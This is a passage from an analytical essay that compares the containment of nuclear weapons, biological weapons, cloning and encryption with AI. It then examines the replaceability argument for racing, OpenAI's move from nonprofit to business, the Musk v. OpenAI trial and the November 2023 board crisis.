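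These delays reflect more than tacit knowledge, because each country also had to produce its uranium or plutonium, and Britain did so with far less money than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that every foreign programme they studied seems to have succeeded with its first test, which counts against the view that the skill is hard to acquire. An American experiment is further evidence against that view. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory gave three young physicists only unclassified information and asked them for a credible design. They produced one but weren't asked to build it. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly.

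Bomb programmes are also hard to hide. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a country needs, including processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and a test site. American intelligence followed even South Africa's small secret programme in reasonable detail. Inspectors could look for signs of a programme after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Fewer countries also wanted the bomb than Kennedy had feared. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one, but they had American protection and decided against it.

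The limits on the spread of nuclear weapons are not guaranteed to last. SIPRI reports that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in May 2026, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document, and that several European governments want a share in French or British nuclear protection. Containment has taken eighty years of continuous effort, and it never applied to the countries that already had the bomb.

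### Biological weapons, cloning and encryption

Biological weapons need no rare material. Anthrax occurs in soil, and the tanks for growing it resemble those in a vaccine factory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

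The treaty therefore failed to stop one of its main signatories from making the weapons. Yet no country openly keeps them today, and no army has used them on a large scale since 1945. One reason may be that generals don't much want them. Germs act slowly, drift with the wind and can infect the side that releases them. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before the treaty, when it already had nuclear weapons. Biological weapons also take skill to make. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and hurt nobody, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain.

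Human cloning has stayed contained without a binding worldwide treaty. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but there is still no confirmed birth of a cloned human. Grace considers this a strong example because countries held back without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks altering human reproduction could have made them more competitive. The New York magazine article on OpenAI argued instead that countries gave cloning up because it offered them so little.

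The magazine seems closer to the truth about cloning. A government that cloned its best physicist would wait over twenty years for the clone to grow up, and the clone might not become a physicist. Infertile couples have other treatments. The risks to the child are also severe. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Gene editing fits Grace's argument better, because parents might want it if it were safe. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, his colleagues condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

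All the conditions were against containing encryption. American law in the early 1990s treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP, which let anyone with a home computer send messages that governments probably couldn't read. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. A later version left the country legally as a printed book, because the export rules for software didn't apply to paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program.

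In January 2000 the US government abandoned most of its controls on exporting encryption. Companies had obeyed them by selling foreigners weaker versions of their products. Many of these used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that a French researcher found the right one by trial and error in eight days in 1995. So for most of the 1990s the rules weakened the protection of ordinary customers abroad, while anyone determined to have strong encryption could get it for free.

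| Technology | What a newcomer needed | Could outsiders see it? | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium, and engineers with practice | Usually | Strong in some countries | Nine nuclear-armed states in 2026 |
| Biological weapons | Natural germs, common equipment and skill | Rarely | Weak in most armies | A near-universal ban, which the Soviet Union broke in secret |
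| Human cloning | Human eggs, surrogate mothers and expert doctors | Not always | Weak | No confirmed birth |
| Strong encryption | A home computer and a copy of the program | No | Strong | Use throughout the world |

### What AI has in common with these cases

Training a frontier model, like making a nuclear bomb, requires a scarce physical input. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Since October 2022 the United States has used this dependence to restrict China's supply of chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because each uses as much electricity as a city. But satellite photographs can't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or doing something harmless, such as recommending films.

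The comparison also weakens over time. A simple bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1945, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year as researchers find more efficient methods. Chip controls that limit a capability to three labs this year may therefore fail to stop thirty labs from reaching it within a few years.

Once the model is trained, its weights are much more like Zimmermann's program. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards. Outsiders may never notice the theft of a copy. But PGP ran on a home computer, while the largest models need several expensive chips, so a thief who has a copy is still limited by scarce chips in how many he can run.

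Tacit knowledge probably protects AI labs less than it protected Los Alamos. Outsiders who have only the documents lack that knowledge, but a competitor can hire the people who have it, as Microsoft nearly did with OpenAI's staff in November 2023. Weapons designers were not free to change employers in this way, and governments tried to keep them from moving between national programmes.

AI differs most from cloning and germ warfare in the demand for it, since companies and governments everywhere want more capable models. Demand is weaker for some capabilities. Few paying customers want help making a virus more contagious, so a lab loses little business by training its model to refuse. But the same knowledge of biology is useful for designing medicines, and customers very much want help with that.

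### Would someone else do it anyway?

These conditions bear directly on the replaceability argument, which a lab might use to justify releasing a model that worries its own safety staff. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Other developers want the capability.
2. They can build it without this lab's help.
3. They will build it soon, whatever this lab does.
4. They will be no more careful with it.
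5. So if this lab holds back, it protects almost nobody and loses money and influence.

For most commercial uses of AI, others clearly want the capability. Whether they can build it depends on chips and skilled people. The argument depends mostly on the claim that they will build it soon. Grace complains that people who see that a delay can't last forever tend to treat it as if it lasted no time at all. Researchers can measure how long the lag is for AI models, and Anthropic provided a test in 2026 by withholding its model Claude Mythos Preview.

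Restraint can also reduce the number of competitors. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues in America not to publish their nuclear results in journals, so that Germany couldn't use them. One of those results showed that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to get. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since Germany never put enough money into a bomb, but secrecy could be useful without preventing the discovery itself. An AI lab that keeps its methods secret may likewise have fewer close rivals, and in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams usually meant less risk.

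A lab's restraint may also influence norms. The biologists who paused their DNA experiments couldn't stop others from continuing, but their pause led to rules that other scientists followed. Such norms work best when most people in a field already partly agree, as they did about He Jiankui.

The argument for racing is stronger if rivals are reckless, because a cautious lab might then feel obliged to win the race itself. Grace built a simple model of this case, in which one side races and ignores safety. The other side can match its speed and have an even chance of winning, or put everything into safety and certainly lose. If the racer gets half the benefit of that safety work, on Grace's numbers the cautious side does best by giving up the race, because a fairly safe win by its rival is better than an unsafe win of its own. This result holds only if the rival uses the research.

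That leaves the words "whatever this lab does". Grace has another game that shows what is wrong with them. Two sides have ten units of wealth each, and building a powerful AI costs one unit. If either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything. If the world survives and only one side has built, it takes the other's ten units. On average, each choice is worth this much to you:

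| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Both sides do best when neither builds, but if one builds, the other loses less by building too. Each will therefore build if it expects the other to, so a lab that says publicly that its rivals will build anyway makes them more likely to do so. Grace thinks it makes sense for the sides to talk to each other, though she sees no point in waiting for a rival that is certain to race.

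She made these numbers up, and the result depends on them. If p is the chance of disaster, building is worth 9 − 20p when the other side holds back and −1 − 10p when it builds. Holding back is worth 0 when the other side holds back and −10 when it builds. Each side therefore does better by building when p is below 45 per cent, and by holding back when p is above 90 per cent, regardless of what the other does. Between those values, each side does better by doing what the other does.

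The two sides also have to agree about the danger. Suppose one lab puts the chance of disaster at 60 per cent and its rival puts it at 10 per cent. The rival will build whatever the first lab does. The worried lab would hold back if its rival did, but now it expects to lose seven units by building and ten by holding back, so it builds too.

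## 2015 to 2022: OpenAI goes from charity to business

In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) called itself a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish their work and share any patents with the world. Altman, Elon Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud computing business and several others had together promised $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement the same day. In that copy, the founders wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website today omits the word "safely".

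The founders were afraid of Google, which had bought DeepMind, a leading AI lab in London, in 2014. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman was using the replaceability argument as a reason to start a lab. In the same email, he suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology on behalf of the world while the staff got "startup-like compensation" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

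Musk's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever recalled, in an email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, that he worried about Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, creating an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI later defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's founders had plenty of what Armstrong and colleagues' racing model terms "enmity" towards a rival before they had any shareholders.

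Musk also doubted from the beginning that OpenAI should be a nonprofit. In November 2015 he told Altman by email that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better, according to founders' correspondence that OpenAI (2024) published in response to his lawsuit. Altman had just described to him a plan in which the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

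### The cost of keeping up with Google

At first the founders didn't think they needed billions. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters were well worth having, but that powerful ideas, which came from top people, mattered more. By June 2017 he had changed his mind and thought 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Google had previously used its extra chips to run more experiments than a university could, but not much larger ones, so the university could still compete. By 2017 researchers had learned to link hundreds of chips for a single experiment, so the lab with the most chips could do work that others couldn't.

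OpenAI had 600 of the graphics processors used for this work, and Sutskever wanted 5,000. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had about 100,000. He expected OpenAI's hardware spending to grow exponentially every year and thought AGI might ultimately require less than $10 billion in hardware spending.

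Donors could probably have provided the $12 million, but they were not going to provide $10 billion. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, far short of the promised $1 billion. Brockman's notes of a November 2017 conversation record Musk complaining that he had supplied 70 per cent of the cash, while other people named on the website had given nothing.

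OpenAI's founders spent months discussing a for-profit company. After a meeting in July 2017, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the computer game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win the "triggering event" for the next step, and on 15 September he registered a public benefit corporation intended as OpenAI's new form.

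The talks failed over control. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the chief executive's job and the final say, and the others refused because they had set out to prevent any one person from controlling AGI. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. They refused that too, and he left the board in February 2018.

Brockman's journal entries from that November later became evidence in court. He wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to turn the nonprofit into a "b-corp", the founders' term for a public benefit corporation, without Musk. He also wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would have been a lie if they became a b-corp three months later. Musk's lawyers quoted these lines to argue that his partners had deceived him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replied with longer extracts. According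 to OpenAI, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and they refused because they didn't want to make a promise they might break.

Both sides chose the extracts that helped their case. They disagree about what Musk's partners told him, but neither disputes that he took part in planning a for-profit company in 2017. Less than two years after the founding statement, the people who wrote it had more or less decided that a charity couldn't pay for what they wanted to build.

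### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter declaring that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that its first duty was to act in humanity's interest. OpenAI expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers that could interfere with that duty. It also expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew.

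The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

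A team that kept this promise would have an enmity near zero towards any careful rival, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model removes most of the reason to cut corners. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. Two labs could both make the promise in good faith, judge each other reckless, and keep racing until one of them built AGI. OpenAI also did not offer to hold back in the meantime. It wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what AGI does to society, and that arguing for safety from outside would be insufficient.

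That last judgment did much to determine what came after, because a charity that had to match Google needed funding on Google's scale. Studying the safety of other people's models would have taken only a few million dollars a year. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise to step aside out of a new set of principles in April 2026, although the Charter was still on its website in June.

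### Investors with a limit

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it was moving most of its roughly 100 staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, because it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. Outsiders could invest in the company and employees could hold a stake in it, but each one's return was capped, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company.

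OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million would keep the first $1 billion the stake earned, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

OpenAI later defended the cap on safety grounds, saying that without one it might have an incentive to capture value without bound and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Suppose the investor with $10 million at stake can choose between a careful plan that is certain to pay $600 million and a reckless one that is equally likely to pay $2 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $1 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. The cap cuts the $2 billion to $1 billion, which lowers the reckless plan's average to $500 million and makes the careful plan the better choice for the investor.

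But if both plans brought in a tenth as much, the careful one would make $60 million and the reckless one would make either $200 million or nothing, for an average of $100 million. The cap would make no difference because neither plan comes near it, so the investor would again prefer the reckless plan. A cap of 100 times their investment restrained investors only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Otherwise, they had the same reasons to hurry as investors in any other company.

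The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, which was the protection for ordinary decisions. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake, and only directors without one could vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. In March 2019, three of the eight directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company.

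OpenAI also said in the announcement that it would focus on developing new technology rather than commercial products. It hoped to put off working out how to make a return until it had created safe AGI.

### Selling GPT-3

That intention lasted about fifteen months. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud, which meant that much of the money would go back to Microsoft as payment for computing. OpenAI also made Microsoft its preferred partner for bringing its technology to market. Microsoft invested another $2 billion over the next few years.

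In June 2020 OpenAI began selling outside developers access to GPT-3, then its most capable language model, without releasing the model's weights. OpenAI said the income would help pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. Because the arrangement served both purposes, it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. In 2019, when it had no product to sell, OpenAI had already withheld the largest version of its previous model, GPT-2, for most of the year.

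Three months later OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still send requests to the model, but only Microsoft could build the underlying technology into its own products. Safety doesn't explain the exclusivity very well, because if it was safe for Microsoft to have the model, some other careful company could presumably have had it too. The licence gave Microsoft an advantage over its competitors. Musk wrote on Twitter that month that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The following year GitHub, which Microsoft owns, started testing Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3.

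Microsoft had no legal control over OpenAI. It had no vote on the nonprofit's board, and its licence excluded AGI. The board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, so a few directors without a financial stake could, on paper, exclude OpenAI's most valuable technology from the deal.

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common account that they left in protest at Microsoft's investment, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the group had its own view of how to build AI carefully and thought it more useful to try it out than to keep arguing with OpenAI's leaders. He had reasons to say this, since Anthropic had by then received billions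 of dollars from Amazon and Google. Still, his denial makes the departures weak evidence that commercial pressure was driving cautious people out of OpenAI.

Anthropic's founding is better evidence about competition. OpenAI's founders had thought they could be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they could be more careful than OpenAI. Each group added another competitor. Anthropic also needed investors straight away, and raised $124 million in its first round.

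### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case, and filed a new one in federal court that August. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman, Brockman and the company of having "stolen a charity". Fortune (2026) reported that the two claims left by the time of the trial were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using money given for a charitable purpose for something else. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping. He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

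OpenAI had asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial. She largely refused in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki, because the two sides disputed too many of the facts. The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April and lasted three weeks.

The jury saw hundreds of pages of emails, messages and notes, including Brockman's journal. Musk testified that he had been a fool to give OpenAI free funding to create a startup. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had attached no promise to his donations, that he had wanted a for-profit company as long as he ran it, and that he sued only after starting a rival, xAI. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyer argued Musk began to object to the change in OpenAI's nonprofit status only after ChatGPT succeeded.

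Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company. One of them, John Coates of Harvard, estimated that it had generated around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That estimate is a good answer to the charge that someone took the charity's money, but it doesn't show whether the charity could still stop a dangerous release.

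On 18 May, after about 90 minutes, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the decision was the judge's, but she adopted it at once. She told the court there was so much evidence for it that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, CNN).

The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The first question on the verdict form, which The Decoder reproduced, was whether Musk had missed the deadline, and the jurors had to stop there if he had. So Musk is right that he lost on what he calls a "calendar technicality", and the verdict does not establish that OpenAI's conversion was lawful.

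The timing is still useful evidence. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he lost if he knew or should have known about the harm before August 2021. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives later cut-off dates for the other claims, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury therefore decided that the conduct he complained of was visible to him at least a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Because the deadline depends on what the person suing could have known, the three years don't begin while the harm is well hidden. This undercuts Musk's protest that the judge had given out a licence to loot charities "if you can keep the looting quiet for a few years".

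Musk needed the betrayal to be recent, so OpenAI had an interest in dating it earlier. In effect OpenAI won by proving the first reply to Roose, that its commercial turn had been in plain view for years. But the turn may have been less obvious to other people than to Musk. He had helped plan a for-profit company in 2017, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at his companies who was on OpenAI's board, kept him informed after he left. Still, anyone could have read about the capped-profit company in 2019 and the Microsoft licence in 2020.

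Musk promised to appeal. An appeal normally has to wait until the court has decided every claim in a case, and Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restrict competition is still undecided. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal sooner. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case, reports that as of August 2026 the judge had not granted his request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In July she had appointed a mediator to try to settle the remaining claims. xAI's appeal, reported in MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), is in a separate lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

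If Musk appeals, he will have to challenge a finding of fact, and higher courts rarely overturn those. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested as much after the verdict, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The use of an advisory jury might help him. A law professor told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so the judge's own findings would have to survive the appeal without the jury's support.

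### How much of the reply holds

By 2021, OpenAI was a business in most ways outsiders would notice. From 2019 it had investors and employees with a claim on its profits, and from 2020 it also had a product for sale and an exclusive deal with one of the largest companies in the world. If Roose meant that money first came in during November 2023, his date is several years too late.

Merchant's stronger claim, that OpenAI was thoroughly corporate from the start, goes too far. Its first backers were rich technologists and technology companies, but they donated their money with no right to any profit, and OpenAI sold nothing of importance for more than four years. Thompson's suspicion of the founders' motives is better supported. Altman wanted pay like a startup's before OpenAI existed, and in a call in September 2017 Musk said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground" as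 they moved away from being a nonprofit. But the founders also told one another in private, with no public to impress, that they were afraid of what Google might do with AGI, so they could easily have been both frightened and ambitious.

OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google from the start. They needed computing power to do that, and to get it they needed investors, who would eventually want a product to sell. If this is right, commercial ownership was partly a result of the race, and removing the owners would not have ended the race. But the founders also chose to race when they decided that a lab had to be at the front to do any good.

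The nonprofit kept legal control throughout these years. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares its tax filings year by year and shows that they kept the old phrase about being unconstrained by a need to generate financial return until 2024. But there is no public record of the nonprofit's directors stopping a major release or deal between 2019 and 2022, so neither they nor the investors knew what would happen if the board tried to stop one.

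## November 2023: the board dismisses its chief executive and loses

OpenAI's nonprofit had nine directors at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, and the other six couldn't agree on replacements. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. None of them worked for the company or held a stake in it. With six directors instead of nine, the board needed four votes instead of five to dismiss the chief executive.

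### Five days

On Friday 17 November Altman was in Las Vegas to watch a Formula One race. He joined a video call, and Sutskever told him he was fired and an announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine's account of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had voted with Sutskever.

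In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit's board the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The board's decision was legally final. Microsoft had no vote and heard the news only minutes before everyone else. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company that afternoon.

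The board kept all its legal powers over the weekend, but investors pressed for Altman's return. They had little basis for a lawsuit because of a warning in OpenAI's operating agreement that they could lose everything they put in. Murati, whom the board had just promoted, also tried to bring him back. When Altman texted her asking whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", she replied "Sam this is very bad", as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

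By Monday, employees had written a letter saying that they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, three days after firing Altman, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

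Many of these employees had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so this was a rare chance to turn them into cash. Few investors would have paid that price for a company that was about to lose its staff. The sale went through early in 2024, after Altman returned.

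On Tuesday night the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. In return, D'Angelo kept his board seat, Altman and Brockman gave up theirs, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

During the crisis, a company lawyer told Toner that the directors would be breaching their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart because they refused to resign. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported that Toner saw this as an attempt to intimidate her. She answered that the nonprofit's mission came first. She had a good legal case, since OpenAI's charitable purposes did not include its own survival.

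### What the board controlled

After his remark about the investors' money, Matt Levine wrote that the directors could legally go on running OpenAI forever, but asked what the point would be if everyone had gone to Microsoft. Aspan (2023) also quoted this question in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*.

The board controlled OpenAI's name, its bank accounts, its contracts and the weights of its models. In Hart and colleagues' example, the owner of a prison has real authority over its manager because the manager can't take the prison with him when he leaves. OpenAI's researchers could take much more with them, and California law generally bars employers from stopping staff who want to join a competitor. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology and owned the computers that ran it. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that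 if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, the computing power, the data and the legal rights to carry on.

Neither the staff nor Microsoft could have done this alone. Seven hundred researchers and engineers can't train a frontier model without computers, and without the staff Microsoft would have had a licence to models that were going out of date. Together they could rebuild most of OpenAI inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit could dismiss Altman and no cap limited the investors' returns. If the directors had refused to give in, they would have destroyed their own organisation, and the same people would have done the same work under fewer restraints. A director who cared only about safety could therefore reasonably have preferred to take Altman back.

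It is less clear how many people would have left. Signing the letter carried little risk, because nobody would have to move if it worked. Each person's decision to leave also depended on what everyone else did. Suppose an engineer held shares worth $3 million at Thrive's price. If nearly all her colleagues stayed, the shares would probably keep much of their value even without Altman. If nearly all of them left, the shares would be almost worthless and she would be working nearly alone. So her best choice was to do what most of them did, like the two sides in the middle range of Grace's game. By Monday afternoon everyone knew that most of the staff had signed.

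For that reason, the 700 signatures are poor evidence of what each person wanted. Some employees probably wanted to protect their shares, while others liked Altman or were angry that nobody would tell them why he had gone. Such motives are hard to infer from a financial stake. Sutskever, for example, started the effort to remove Altman, yet he testified in 2026 that his own stake was by then worth about $7 billion.

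Microsoft's role is also disputed. At the trial, Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. He said Microsoft had asked the board for clarity, tried to stabilise OpenAI, and planned to hire its staff if necessary. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) also reports that one of Musk's lawyers called Microsoft instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. Both accounts of the reinstatement could be right. Nadella may have meant the job offers only as a precaution, but they made the employees' threat credible, and the directors could not counter it.

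### Was the dispute about safety?

The board said it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* quoted the statement at length, and the statement contains no example of what he had concealed. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff the next day that the decision had nothing to do with safety or finance. When Shear took over, he said the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The Decoder reported that Toner, in her first interview afterwards, also attributed the dismissal to a lack of trust rather than to worries about safety.

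The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, reached a similar conclusion in March 2024 after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It found that the board had been within its rights to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

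This review warrants caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and because OpenAI published only the summary. But the main finding doesn't depend on their good faith, since Toner had already said much the same thing.

Toner gave details in May 2024, saying the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she also said Altman hadn't told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. She accused him of giving the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and of lying to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote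 a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot. If he had replaced her with an ally, the board would have split three to three.

OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary legal arrangement that earned him nothing. ChatGPT used technology much like what developers could already buy, and the company expected little from it, so the launch may not have seemed worth mentioning to the directors. The directors disagreed, at least in hindsight. Zilis, who was still on the board when ChatGPT launched, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing it without telling them. She has four children with Musk, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

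Most of the people involved later testified under oath at the trial. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge that Toner testified that Sutskever had come to her first, and that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single incident. Sutskever said he had been worried for about a year and had spent months collecting evidence. He thought Altman's conduct did not create an environment where people could develop AI safely.

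Murati's testimony was more damaging to Altman because she had helped to bring him back. She said that he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", set executives against one another, and at times deceived her. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to explain itself, because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)).

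She also described an incident directly related to safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported Murati's testimony that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared one model to skip that review. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, discusses another case, in which someone at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Of the incidents in these accounts, the Indian test comes closest to a commercial partner acting before a safety check was complete.

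Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person" and had not tried to deceive the board. He blamed the conflict on misunderstandings and called his removal an "incredible betrayal". Taylor and Summers had written in 2024 that they found him forthcoming in their own dealings. The jury did not have to decide whether he had deceived the board.

The accusers relied on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In an earlier deposition, Sutskever said many of the screenshots in the 52-page memo he sent to the independent directors came from Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of the stories with the people involved. The directors' conclusions about Altman therefore depended a good deal on her. Her testimony about the safety review is stronger evidence, because Altman made the statement to her.

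Nobody has produced evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular release, or that he was hiding something to make money for investors, so it is wrong to describe the affair as a simple fight between safety and profit. But safety was still relevant, because OpenAI's directors had the right to stop a dangerous model and depended on the chief executive to tell them when there was one. If they couldn't believe what he told them about testing, they had little chance of using that right when it was needed.

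### Capital or incompetence

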